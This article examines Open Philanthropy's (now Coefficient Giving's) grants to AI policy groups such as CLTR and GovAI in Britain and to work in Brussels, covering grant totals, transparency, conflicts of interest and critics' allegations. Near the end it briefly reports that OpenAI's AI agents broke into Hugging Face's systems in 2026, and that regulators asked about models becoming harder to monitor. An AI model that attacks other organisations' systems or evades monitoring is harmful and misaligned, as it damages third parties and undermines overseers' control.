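# Open Philanthropy's funding of AI policy groups in Britain and Brussels, and the dispute over it

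## The funder, the policy groups and the grants

Open Philanthropy, which has operated as Coefficient Giving since November 2025, is an American grantmaker with offices in San Francisco. It is one of the largest funders of work on catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence (AI). Some of its money goes to policy groups, meaning think tanks and research institutes that brief ministers, officials and legislators on how to govern AI. Most of the European recipients are British. A much smaller sum has gone to work in Brussels, the centre of European Union lawmaking, including the AI Act.

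From 2023 on, journalists and critics questioned how much influence a single American funder, Open Philanthropy, had gained over AI policy in Europe. Much of that argument depends on who received what, and when.

### Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures

The money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, a former journalist. Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between their foundation, Good Ventures, and GiveWell, a charity evaluator that looks for cost-effective ways to help people. Open Philanthropy's staff advise on where the couple's fortune should go. The funder counts more than $4 billion in grants since 2014, according to a copy of its home page kept by Longterm Wiki, a website that compiles records on AI safety organisations. Only part of this concerns AI. The funder also pays for medical research, farm animal welfare and many other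 causes, and GiveWell reports that it has committed $175 million for 2026 to opportunities GiveWell recommends.

Open Philanthropy has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways to do good, and that produced much of the early work on AI risk. In 2020 the Committee for Effective Altruism Support reviewed a proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), and Open Philanthropy based the size of the grant on the committee members' combined judgments. Open Philanthropy sent GovAI's next grant, in December 2021, through the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement.

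Open Philanthropy writes that it "recommended" a grant, where most foundations would write that they made one. Its staff or a committee assess a proposal and decide the sum, and Good Ventures pays many of the resulting grants. The two organisations work closely enough to share text. Good Ventures' *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience*, which announces one of the British grants, repeats Open Philanthropy's announcement almost word for word, including the "we" in a promise of further money. Sometimes the money passes through another charity, as it did with the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which assists university researchers, in 2020 and the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2021.

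Older pages list these grants under Open Philanthropy, and newer databases list them under Coefficient Giving, the funder's new name. All the grants below with a known date were made before the name change.

### Three policy groups

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) is a London think tank that works on extreme risks, chiefly from AI and biology. According to an entry on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism, CLTR gives governments expert advice, runs workshops, helps to place specialists inside government, and does "red-teaming" of policy decisions, which means probing them for weaknesses. Its main audience is the British government. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, says CLTR has spent several years working directly with senior officials on AI and biosecurity.

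GovAI is a research institute that began at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute and later became independent. It studies how governments and companies could manage advanced AI and trains people who want careers in the subject, so it has influence through its alumni as well as its papers. Open Philanthropy calls this training a "talent pipeline" in its notices, and several of the grants are for field-building, which means fellowships and other support that bring more people into a field.

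The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), formerly the International Center for Future Generations, works from Brussels and has its legal seat in the Netherlands. Steven Schuurman, a Dutch software entrepreneur, and Laurens de Groot founded it. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports 35 full-time equivalent staff and spending of €7.28 million for the year, across programmes on advanced AI, biotechnology, neurotechnology and climate interventions. CFG mainly addresses the EU institutions and national governments. It has pressed for a "CERN for AI", an international institute that would conduct potentially dangerous research on the most capable models under democratic oversight. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had suggested a version of that idea in 2024.

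### The grants to CLTR and GovAI

In August 2024, according to Open Philanthropy's *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience*, the funder recommended £4,000,000 to CLTR over three years as general support, which a recipient may spend on any of its work. It also promised to match every pound that CLTR raised elsewhere, up to a further £3,000,000. The award could reach £7,000,000, but only if other donors gave £3,000,000. It falls under both biosecurity and AI, with no published split between them.

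GovAI has received many more grants over a longer period. The amounts below come from Open Philanthropy's list of grants to GovAI and from notices of individual grants. The months for several grants come from Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)*.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Length (where known) and purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | GovAI | $450,000 | General support, for visits by two senior researchers and a postdoctoral researcher |
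| December 2021 | GovAI | $2,537,600 | Two years; research and field-building |
| September 2022 | GovAI | $50,532 | Workshop on compute strategy (policy on the computing power behind AI) |
| September 2022 | GovAI | $19,200 | A research assistant |
| May 2023 | GovAI | $3,000,000 | General support |
| August 2024 | CLTR | £4,000,000 ($5,119,246) | Three years; general support, plus match funding of up to £3,000,000 |
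| October 2024 | GovAI | $2,500,000 | General support |
| November 2024 | GovAI | $400,000 | Two years; general support |
| November 2024 | GovAI | $600,000 | General support |
| February 2025 | GovAI | $2,995,207 | General support, in two grants |
| February 2025 | GovAI | $441,613 | Field-building |
| May 2025 | GovAI | Not given in the June notice | Support that preceded the June grant |
| June 2025 | GovAI | $2,800,000 | General support, for research and training |

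The GovAI grants with known amounts add up to $15.8 million. That is a minimum, because Good Ventures' June 2025 notice, *GovAI*, mentions the May grant without giving its amount. About four-fifths of the known total is general support. More than three-fifths of the total arrived in the nine months from October 2024 to June 2025. Grants before May 2023 came to $3.1 million.

Open Philanthropy at one point listed GovAI's May 2023 grant at $1,500,000, with a note that it had updated the figure in March 2024. Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI* lists the same grant at $3,000,000, with an update in July 2024. Anyone who correctly added up GovAI's 2023 funding in the spring of 2024 would therefore have reached a lower total than the one now on record.

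GovAI has other donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave it $756,000 in 2025, mostly as matching funds.

The August 2024 award appears to have been CLTR's first from Open Philanthropy, though the evidence is indirect. This matters for the dispute because most of the critical reporting came before the award. When Open Philanthropy renews its support for a group, it usually adds a line such as "This follows our May 2023 support", and such lines link the larger GovAI grants from June 2025 back to May 2020. The CLTR notice has no such line. However, the notice of the May 2023 grant to GovAI refers back to December 2021 and omits two small grants from September 2022, so the wording alone cannot rule out a minor earlier payment to CLTR.

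CLTR's known early income came from other funders. By June 2022, according to the EA Forum, it had received over $2.8 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $100,000 from the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund. Its 2022 annual report also mentions more than £1 million from a private foundation. It seems likely that CLTR had backers from the world of effective altruism well before 2024 but was not yet a direct grantee of Open Philanthropy. The published grants would not have supported a critic's claim in 2023 that it was one.

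### Other grants in Britain and Brussels

The largest of the remaining British awards that Open Philanthropy lists is $5,423,018 to the University of Oxford for the Oxford AI Governance Initiative, slightly more in dollars than the fixed part of CLTR's award. Another $35,000 went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative to support research at Oxford.

Some of the smaller awards pay for direct contact with policymakers. Open Philanthropy recommended $636,000 over two years to the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, the former prime minister's policy organisation, for a team under Jakob Mökander to publish papers on AI governance, host roundtables and prepare policy briefings. Unlike the awards to CLTR, this grant is tied to a project, and it goes to a large institute that does much besides AI. The Swift Centre, a forecasting group, received $200,000 to run forecasting workshops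 for British policymakers and publish a report on them. Pivotal Research, which runs research fellowships in London for students interested in global catastrophic risks, received £686,000 (about $866,000).

The clearest Brussels case is a $461,069 grant to Training for Good for its EU Tech Policy Fellowship, which prepares people for careers in European technology policy. This field-building grant pays to train people who may later work in or around the EU institutions, rather than paying a think tank to argue for a position.

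### Who pays for the Centre for Future Generations

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) has an AI programme and a Brussels address, and it comes up in the same debate, but it has different funders. Its *Policy Plan 2026-2028* (2025) names two seed funders, the Dreamery Foundation and the Tanka Foundation. The Dreamery Foundation is part of the philanthropy of Schuurman, who also chairs CFG's board. The seed money covers CFG's baseline costs for its first five years, and the Powoki Foundation adds general operating support.

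Other donors pay for particular programmes. The Centre for Future Generations has listed them by name on its website:

- the Silicon Valley Community Foundation
- the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund
- the LAD Climate Fund, by way of DAFgiving360, which administers charitable accounts for donors
- the Long Term for Planet and People foundation
- the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government body, which funds a project on the governance of solar geoengineering
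- Giving What We Can USA
- ACX Grants, a programme of the blogger Scott Alexander, together with the funding platform Manifund

On a newer version of the page, the Centre for Future Generations shows its programme funders only as logos. It has also announced a grant from Giving Green for its climate work.

CFG's list of funders does not include Open Philanthropy, Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures, and no grant from any of them to CFG is known. The list does include the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manages giving for many separate donors, and CFG does not name the donor behind that money. The list therefore cannot completely rule out a grant from Moskovitz and Tuna, though the missing name is not evidence of one.

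In its application for the $30,000 ACX grant, CFG told Manifund that experts at Open Philanthropy and several other organisations had given input on its scenarios for the future of AI. Some of CFG's smaller funders also have close ties to effective altruism. Giving What We Can, for example, developed within the movement. It is fair to say that CFG gets some of its programme money from effective altruist circles, but the evidence does not show that it is a grantee of Open Philanthropy.

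The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) has since given up the AI work that brought it into the debate. It announced in *CFG's Advanced AI programme finds a new home* that its board would move the existing portfolio into a new foundation, Arq, under Max Reddel, who had led the programme. CFG made the move between November 2025, when its board approved a plan that still included advanced AI among its programmes for 2026, and June 2026, when Europe 2031 (2026), a scenario about Europe's future with AI, listed two of its co-authors as Arq staff. CFG describes Arq as "financially and operationally independent" and says it will keep working on AI among other technologies.

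It is less clear who funds Arq. CFG's announcement names no funder. Europe 2031 discloses that Arq covered limited costs, such as the website and professional translation, and that the project took no money from the AI industry. This leaves open where Arq's own income comes from. CFG's donors may or may not have continued to fund the team at Arq. Until Arq's funders are known, it can't be counted as a grantee of Coefficient Giving or ruled out as one.

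### The British and Brussels totals

Grants of known size to CLTR and GovAI total $20.9 million. Grants to Oxford, the Tony Blair Institute, the Swift Centre and Pivotal Research bring the British total to about $28.1 million. This excludes GovAI's May 2025 grant and any match funding for CLTR. The fellowship aimed at Brussels received $461,069, about one-sixtieth of the British total.

The comparison is rough. The British figure includes work on biosecurity and general forecasting, some of the grants run for several years, and GovAI's research is not only about Britain. The Brussels figure leaves out international organisations that keep some staff in the city. No plausible correction would close a gap that large.

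About 70 per cent of the $20.9 million for CLTR and GovAI dates from August 2024 or later, so the funder has more financial weight in British AI policy now than when the criticism began. The size of its presence in Brussels depends heavily on whether CFG is counted as an Open Philanthropy group. The known grants there cover one training programme, whereas CFG is a large operation that in 2025 alone spent more than fifteen times the value of the Training for Good grant.

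## Why Open Philanthropy funds AI policy work and what it discloses

By 2020, Open Philanthropy had made 37 grants meant at least partly to improve AI governance, its term for the laws, norms, company policies and institutions that shape the effects of AI. Six went to Oxford University and none to a group in Brussels. Luke Muehlhauser, who oversees this work, explained the reasoning that year in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*.

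### The reasoning in 2020

Muehlhauser begins in 1991, when the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on nuclear proliferation as the Soviet Union broke up. Carnegie's president arranged a briefing on its report for two American senators, Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. The senators then introduced a law to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons, and one of the report's authors helped to draft it. By 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. Open Philanthropy hoped to fund something comparable for AI and accepted that it might never succeed.

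Open Philanthropy is concerned with "transformative AI", meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Such software need not be as intelligent as people. A narrow system would qualify if it automated part of nuclear command and caused a large war. In 2020 Open Philanthropy tied this focus to longtermism, the view that humanity's long-run future deserves great weight in today's decisions.

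Nobody can be confident which policies would help. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the danger, or it might favour countries with lower safety standards. Muehlhauser calls this "sign uncertainty", because the funder cannot tell whether achieving a goal would do good or harm.

He illustrates the effect of possible harm with an invented $1 million grant. If the grant has a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or $25,000 per unit. If it also has a 20 per cent chance of doing 100 units of harm, its expected value falls to 0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 units, or $50,000 per unit. The expected value is still positive, but the grant may no longer meet the funder's threshold for benefit per dollar.

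Open Philanthropy therefore looked for "intermediate goals", nearer-term changes that would make a good outcome more likely. It funded research into how AI might develop and which of these goals were worth pursuing. It funded advocacy only for goals its staff already favoured, such as better ways to establish that advanced AI systems are safe. It also funded field-building, and training and advice for governments and companies.

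Muehlhauser lists GovAI under both research and field-building. On this reasoning, GovAI was worth funding even if it never endorsed a policy, because it would help work out which policies were good and train people to pursue them. That role is more modest than lobbying, though it could be more influential in the long run. CLTR, which was not yet a known grantee, fits best under advice to governments.

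Open Philanthropy published no list of the goals it favoured because, Muehlhauser wrote, staff expectations were still changing too much. The explanation is reasonable, but without a list, outsiders have no stated agenda to compare with what grantees recommend.

### The case since 2020

In *Why We Fund Both Progress and Safety* (2025), Alexander Berger, the chief executive, and Emily Oehlsen made a broader argument that does not depend on longtermism. They describe the reduction of catastrophic AI risk as a public good. Everyone benefits from it, including those who pay nothing, so companies have too little commercial reason to fund it. Competition adds to the problem, since a company that slows down to be careful may fall behind one that does not. Governments could fill the gap but have reacted slowly. Berger and Oehlsen compare this with the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, which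 no company or country had an incentive to give up alone.

This is the strongest version of the funder's case. It gives someone outside the industry a reason to fund work on AI risk and to spend some of that money on policy, but much less reason to think any particular policy is right. Berger and Oehlsen concede that safety rules can do damage, citing restrictions on nuclear power and American environmental reviews that delay clean energy projects.

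The funder has nonetheless become more willing to name policies. In 2020 Muehlhauser could not say whether tighter regulation would help. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen list work they find valuable, though the funder has paid for only some of it. The list includes think tanks, research on international institutions, and proposals to make large AI developers adopt safety practices, such as California's SB 53. Berger and Oehlsen remain sceptical of rules that would do little about the worst risks.

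In 2024, Open Philanthropy also began to invite applications for AI governance work. Its *Request for proposals* covered six subjects: technical tools for governance, government policy, company policy, international agreements, law, and analysis of how AI might cause a catastrophe. It excluded work without major relevance to global catastrophic risk. Its examples of suitable training programmes included GovAI's fellowships and the Talos Fellowship, which prepares people for careers in European AI policy. By October 2024, the applications had overwhelmed the staff, and the funder became more selective.

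The call closed on 25 January 2026. According to Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, the funder expected its spending on AI governance to keep growing that year, but wanted staff to spend more time finding gaps themselves. That gives more weight to a small staff's judgement of what the field lacks. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a later call, seeks founders for new AI safety initiatives. A separate call in June 2026 went beyond catastrophic risk. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes $10–30 million for work on how AI affects health in poorer countries, including policy development.

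The scale of funding has changed a great deal. Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI* counts more than 570 grants, including grants for technical research. Policy work in Britain is a small part of this. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports a $36 million grant to Redwood Research, an American group that works on controlling AI systems. That is more than all the British awards of known size in the previous section combined.

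### Why Britain and Brussels

Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published a rationale for working in Britain or the EU. Its AI governance call was open to applicants from any country, and when Berger and Oehlsen discuss political strategy, they mean American politics.

Coefficient Giving comments most clearly on Europe in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), first published when the funder was still called Open Philanthropy. The piece says that a group working on European policy benefits from "identifiably European funders", because a policy group's donors affect its standing with the people it hopes to persuade. Many leading grantees want less than half of their income to come from any single source such as Good Ventures, so each dollar they raise elsewhere lets them accept about one more from Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving sometimes offers a formal match to encourage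 grantees to find other donors.

CLTR's match funding is consistent with this policy. The same reasoning implies that depending on American money is a handicap for a British or Brussels group, which is close to what some critics say. It might also help explain why so little of the money has gone to Brussels, but Open Philanthropy has not said so.

### Replies to critics

In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, accused wealthy donors of manufacturing public distrust of AI. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson replied to Fortune that AI had enormous potential and that leaders across the political spectrum also saw unprecedented risks in it. The spokesperson added, "We support thoughtful nonpartisan work to help manage those risks" (Roytburg, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, 2025).

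"Nonpartisan" is a limited claim, because a group can avoid siding with any political party and still campaign for a law. The statement also did not cover how much of the field depends on one funder.

The 2025 essays answer more of the objections, mostly without naming critics. To show that the funder supports people who disagree, Berger and Oehlsen cite two studies of whether language models help people make biological weapons. The studies had conflicting results, and the funder had supported the groups behind both. It also held an essay contest on AI risk and gave the top prize to a paper that strongly challenged the funder's views. These are good examples of open disagreement about the size of catastrophic risks, but they would not reassure someone who thinks discrimination or corporate power should come first, because the AI governance call excluded work on smaller-scale harms.

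Coefficient Giving acknowledges that it and Good Ventures provide "a concentrated share" of philanthropic money for AI safety, and it asks other donors to correct its blind spots. It also admits that it was slow to expand its funding of technical safety research. Its staff advise more than 20 other donors, so more donors does not necessarily mean more independent judgement. But Open Philanthropy noted in 2024 that these donors, taken together, did not act on most of its recommendations, which is evidence that they think for themselves.

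### What the grants database shows

A typical entry in Open Philanthropy's grants database gives the recipient, amount, date and broad purpose. It rarely includes the proposal, the reasons for approving it or the results. The entry for CLTR has four sentences, which give the grant's amount and term, the match, a one-line description of CLTR, and the grant's two focus areas.

The staff know far more than this. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, an investigator typically spends one to three months on a proposal and asks the applicant for about 20 hours of work. The investigator then writes up the case for senior staff, who decide whether to approve it. After payment, staff usually ask for news about every six months, often by telephone. They require written reports only in certain cases, such as when they are legally necessary for a foreign charity. Coefficient Giving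 tells grantees that it typically does not see the reports that the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, one of its payment partners, collects.

Older entries sometimes gave more detail. Longterm Wiki's *Global Priorities Institute — General Support* reproduces the entry for an Oxford research centre that received its first support by 2019. The entry describes plans to hire three research fellows and two operations staff, rent a larger office, host visitors and hold seminars. CLTR's grant was also general support, so the type of grant does not by itself explain why its entry lacks such detail. Even Longterm Wiki's *Centre for the Governance of AI — Compute Strategy Workshop*, which covers a GovAI grant about one-hundredth the size of CLTR's, lists the kinds of experts who would attend and what they would discuss.

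Open Philanthropy's entry for the CLTR award does not explain why the grant runs for three years. The funder told applicants to its 2024 call that it usually starts a new grantee on $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. CLTR received about $1.7 million a year, before any match, in what seems to have been its first award. There may be a good reason for the longer commitment, and CLTR may not have applied through that call.

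Dates can also mislead. According to a note in the Global Priorities Institute entry, Open Philanthropy added money in August 2019 and raised the original figure to match. A reader who relies on the headline amount would assign all of the money to the earlier date.

None of this is unusually secretive for a large foundation. The Ford Foundation, for example, describes one $100,000 grant in a single sentence, along with its start and end dates. The CLTR entry is sparse mainly in comparison with what Open Philanthropy used to publish.

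### Why the funder publishes less than it did

In its early years, Open Philanthropy treated transparency as a core value. Until September 2016, it published an in-depth account of most grants and aimed to include its reservations as well as its hopes. Co-founder Holden Karnofsky announced the end of that default in *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* (Karnofsky, 2016). He also said the organisation would use the word "transparency" less, because people took it to mean that the funder would explain everything.

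Open Philanthropy cut back its public explanations partly because they took so much time. Karnofsky had spent more than 70 hours on two blog posts about AI risk, and the public had offered few useful criticisms. The funder had also stopped using the same document for internal approval and publication, so each public account now meant extra work. This justifies dropping the long accounts, but it is a weaker reason for omitting a paragraph of explanation for a grant worth millions, since the 70 hours went into making the case for a whole field.

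Karnofsky also worried that detailed accounts of policy grants could help a grantee's opponents anticipate its plans, and that critics might misread or harass the funder. The first concern is legitimate, but it is strongest when a grantee advises ministers and officials, which is also when the public has most reason to ask questions. Publishing the reasoning after a grant ends would protect the grantee's plans and still let outsiders judge the decision. At present, they cannot tell what the funder hoped CLTR would achieve, what doubts it had, or what would count as failure.

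Open Philanthropy says it publishes almost all of its grants but may omit one for safety or privacy, or because the grantee works on a contentious political issue. It publishes only some of its research contracts. It does not say how many grants it has left out, so any total an outsider compiles is a minimum. Since 2023, most entries for grants to individuals have omitted the recipient's name, which protects students but makes it harder to find out whether someone now working in government once received the funder's support.

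Some grants also reach recipients by routes that their lists of donors may not reveal. Coefficient Giving recommends grants through donor-advised funds, which are accounts that a larger charity holds and pays out on a donor's advice. One of these is at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. CFG lists that foundation as a funder, but this is not evidence that Coefficient Giving recommended a grant to CFG. Coefficient Giving also tells grantees that they may leave it out of the acknowledgements in their publications. Karnofsky noted that staff sometimes advise Good Ventures on gifts outside the funder's focus areas, which the database does not cover.

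### Conflicts of interest

Many of the funder's staff have personal ties to the groups it supports. Under Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, anyone who investigates a grant must list relevant relationships and financial interests, including relatives, partners, close friends and former employers, and update the list at least once a year. The legal team can require the investigator to tell the people who approve the grant about a conflict, bring in an independent reviewer, or withdraw. The policy discourages staff from joining grantees' boards and bars them from trading shares on a restricted list.

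These are sensible internal controls, but outsiders can no longer check how they work. Open Philanthropy used to include staff relationships in its public accounts of grants. According to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, it generally stopped in August 2017 and removed most of the earlier disclosures from its website, partly to protect the privacy of staff and grantees. Privacy is a fair concern where a disclosure names a partner or a friend. But the change is a serious loss for outsiders, because in a small field these ties are among the first things a sceptic would want to know. The funder could still have disclosed that a conflict existed and how it was handled, without naming anyone.

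The published summary of the policy covers the interests of individual staff but not the organisation's own investments in AI. The organisation has promised some of the future proceeds from those investments to a malaria charity, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026).

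## What journalists and critics alleged, and the replies

Journalists who looked into effective altruist money in British politics in 2023 found solid evidence of payments and jobs, but much less evidence of what the money had changed.

### The reporting of 2023

In April 2023, the left-wing website Novara Media published an early article on the subject, *Effective Altruism Is Infiltrating UK Politics and It’s Time We Woke Up*. Tiratelli (2023) reported that the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, an informal group of British parliamentarians, had received £242,000 from donors including Moskovitz and Tallinn. This funding is the article's clearest link between Parliament and Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, though the article does not give his share.

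The article also reports payments that it does not connect to Open Philanthropy. In one, a new group called Labour for the Long Term gave Wes Streeting, then Labour's health spokesman, £30,000 for a policy adviser. The group would not name its donors, but told Tiratelli that they were all Labour supporters giving in a personal capacity. It also said that it did not align itself with longtermism or effective altruism.

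CLTR was described as part of a "revolving door" between research centres and the civil service, a phrase from an unnamed source in the Cabinet Office. Two former civil servants founded it. Tiratelli put its funding at over £2 million a year, with a substantial part from Tallinn and the American author Sam Harris. This fits the grant record, which shows Open Philanthropy's first known award to CLTR sixteen months later.

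Tiratelli's main complaint was that the movement kept choosing market-friendly policies, especially on housing, though the headline used the word "infiltrating". AI was a minor theme. Since 2014, Tiratelli had followed the movement's advice to give away a tenth of one's income, and thought many of its causes worthwhile.

In September 2023, Laurie Clarke applied the argument to AI in a Politico article headlined "How Silicon Valley Doomers are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans". Later critics relied on the article. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, cites it when arguing that fears of extinction drew attention away from harms that companies were already causing. "Shaping" is a causal claim, so it needs more support than a list of who paid or knew whom.

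The Citizens, a non-profit journalism organisation, produced the most detailed list a month later. It examined the Frontier AI Taskforce, a new government body working on the most capable AI models. Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* set out the findings on four people.

| Taskforce member | Reported ties |
|---|---|
| Matt Clifford | The DeepMind founders Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman invested in Entrepreneur First, the company Clifford co-founded |
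| Yoshua Bengio | Google gave or pledged $10 million from 2016 to Mila, the research institute Bengio founded |
| David Krueger | About $2.3 million from effective altruist bodies; helped Mila to obtain $2.4 million from Open Philanthropy |
| Paul Christiano | Former OpenAI employee and former technical adviser to Open Philanthropy |

Only Krueger and Christiano had direct ties to Open Philanthropy. Clifford's and Bengio's main reported ties were to Google or the founders of DeepMind, which Google owns, so the article is as much about AI companies as about effective altruism. The article doesn't break down Krueger's $2.3 million, and a research grant is different from personal income.

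Byline Times inferred from these ties that the Taskforce might neglect public safety for the sake of private interests, but it did not identify any decision that the ties explained. The government had promised that appointments would follow its normal conflict-of-interest policy, but the department responsible did not explain what this meant in practice.

By December the language was harsher. An opinion piece in Spiked (2023) declared that "The weirdos have captured Westminster" and blamed the money of Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur convicted of fraud. Naming Bankman-Fried alongside Moskovitz makes Moskovitz's grants look suspicious but provides no evidence about them.

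### Later criticism

Politico's reporting from Washington on congressional fellows funded by Open Philanthropy offered a model for later coverage, which was to identify a fellow and then look at what the fellow's office did next. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper for the European advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, gives the example of Max Katz, whom Open Philanthropy's Technology Policy Fellowship placed with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later helped lead the Senate's work on AI policy. Loi and colleagues say this demonstrates a direct channel of influence. The placement demonstrates access, but they do not describe anything Heinrich did on Katz's advice.

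A similar question arose in Brussels as core parts of the AI Act neared enforcement. MLex's *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?* described effective altruism as one of the forces competing to decide which risks regulators should put first.

In 2026 Trump administration officials also attacked effective altruism. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes their campaign, which included a post from the Department of War that read "Americanism, not effective altruism". The administration opposes AI regulation and associates the movement with exaggerated fears that lead to regulation. AlgorithmWatch has nearly the opposite worry, that the movement diverts governments from holding AI companies to account. Both critics could still be right that the movement is influential.

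### Speculative risks and present harms

AlgorithmWatch says it takes long-term risks seriously but objects to reasoning in which they override everything else. Multiplying even a 1 per cent chance of extinction by a nearly endless number of future people gives a result that outweighs any harm to people alive today. But the 1 per cent is only a judgement, because nobody can measure how often superintelligent AI destroys humanity. Researchers instead ask experts for their opinions and then treat the answers as measured frequencies.

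Loi and colleagues also argue that a distant catastrophe costs a company nothing this year, whereas rules on discrimination or working conditions might cost it money. A company can therefore, in their view, pay for safety research and look responsible while avoiding accountability for what its products already do. As evidence of the imbalance, they cite $336 million from Open Philanthropy for research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. That figure is for technical research, so it is weak evidence about spending on policy.

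The philosophical part of this criticism is strongest against the funder's 2020 rationale and weaker against the later public-good argument, which does not depend on longtermism.

Companies may like to talk about catastrophic risk, but they did not welcome binding rules on it, which weakens the commercial argument too. The evidence comes from the AI Now Institute, which shares many of AlgorithmWatch's concerns. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required the largest AI companies to document and review the safety of a narrow class of advanced models. Much of the technology industry fought the bill, including OpenAI, which lobbied against it. Anthropic gave it only hedged support, and the governor vetoed it.

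Events in 2026 also made the "speculative" charge harder to sustain. OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November how many safety incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Uuk writes for the Future of Life Institute, which has a stake in the argument, but the account summarises reporting by the news site Rapporteur.

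An AI agent that attacks another organisation's computers is a present harm by any reasonable standard, including AlgorithmWatch's. The incidents do not show that AI could cause human extinction, or settle whether governments have neglected discrimination, surveillance or the treatment of workers.

The British evidence on that point is mixed. In February 2025 the government said that its AI Security Institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", the kind of narrowing critics had feared. But Sunak, whom critics thought the doomers had captured, had given the institute a broader remit than his successors did. According to Fortune (2025), he originally asked it to work on societal issues as well, including the manipulation of public opinion and bias in systems used for transport and emergency services.

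The Commission in Brussels is questioning OpenAI and Anthropic. Uuk reports that it is also consulting on a template for assessing how some uses of AI affect fundamental rights. AlgorithmWatch develops tools for such assessments. They become a legal duty only in December 2027, however, so a critic can still fairly say that protections for individual rights are arriving later.

### From funded posts into government

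Kanishka Narayan became Britain's junior minister for AI and online safety in 2025. Transformer, a publication about AI, praised him in *Britain's new AI minister actually 'gets' AI* and reported that the head of his office, Tom Blake, was a former Open Philanthropy fellow. Transformer disclosed in the same article that Open Philanthropy was its primary funder. It also quoted the interim director of AI policy at CLTR, a think tank that Open Philanthropy also supported. The director had talked to Narayan about losing control of AI models and about their misuse.

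There is no evidence that Blake or CLTR changed Narayan's mind about anything, though it is easy to see why such a small world makes outsiders suspicious. Narayan had already worked as a civil servant, an investment banker, a technology investor and an adviser to Labour on technology. In public he spoke mostly about adopting AI and spreading its benefits around the country, although he also said that both catastrophic and more immediate risks deserved discussion. If his career explains his views, his years in venture capital could do so just as easily. The example also predates the government of Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

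The same question arises in Brussels about the AI Act's scientific panel, a group of experts who advise on general-purpose models. Uuk names Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as its chair and Nicolas Moës as its vice-chair. It is unclear whether Open Philanthropy has funded the work of either, and their posts alone are not evidence that it has. The grants database cannot fully settle the question because many entries for individuals omit the name.

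The panel is also only one source of advice, since the AI Act has a separate Advisory Forum. In November 2026 the forum's members elected two co-chairs, one from the European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and the other from a Portuguese AI company.

People also move towards the AI companies. In 2025 Sunak, by then a former prime minister, sought advice on a paid post as a senior adviser to Anthropic from ACOBA, the committee that advised former ministers on such jobs (ACOBA, *Business Appointment Application*, 2025). In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was leaving the funder after nearly seven years to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude.

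Supporters of fellowships can reply that governments need people who understand AI, and that without outside money more of those people would come straight from AI companies. That is a good reason to fund training, but not to withhold the names of recipients who later take government jobs.

### Money in AI companies

Open Philanthropy's first large financial tie to an AI company was a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017. The money was a donation. OpenAI adopted its "capped-profit" structure, which let it take investment, in 2019. The grant was awkward because Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and lived with Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director. The Citizens (2023), in the longer report behind the Byline Times article, found it unclear whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI. Moskovitz later fell out with OpenAI's leaders as it became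 more of a business.

Anthropic is a more serious case, because Moskovitz and Tuna invested in it. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces part of a New York Times report from 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares went on public sale. Moskovitz was one of the company's earliest investors and served as a non-voting observer on its board. In early 2025 the couple moved their stake, now worth billions of dollars, into a non-profit so that they would not profit personally from selling it. Their spokesman declined to name the non-profit.

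Until that transfer, the couple owned part of a leading AI company while their foundation paid for advice on how governments should treat such companies. CLTR's award and $6.5 million of GovAI's grants date from between May 2023 and November 2024, when the couple still held that stake. Journalists could fairly raise questions about this in 2023 without proving a bad motive.

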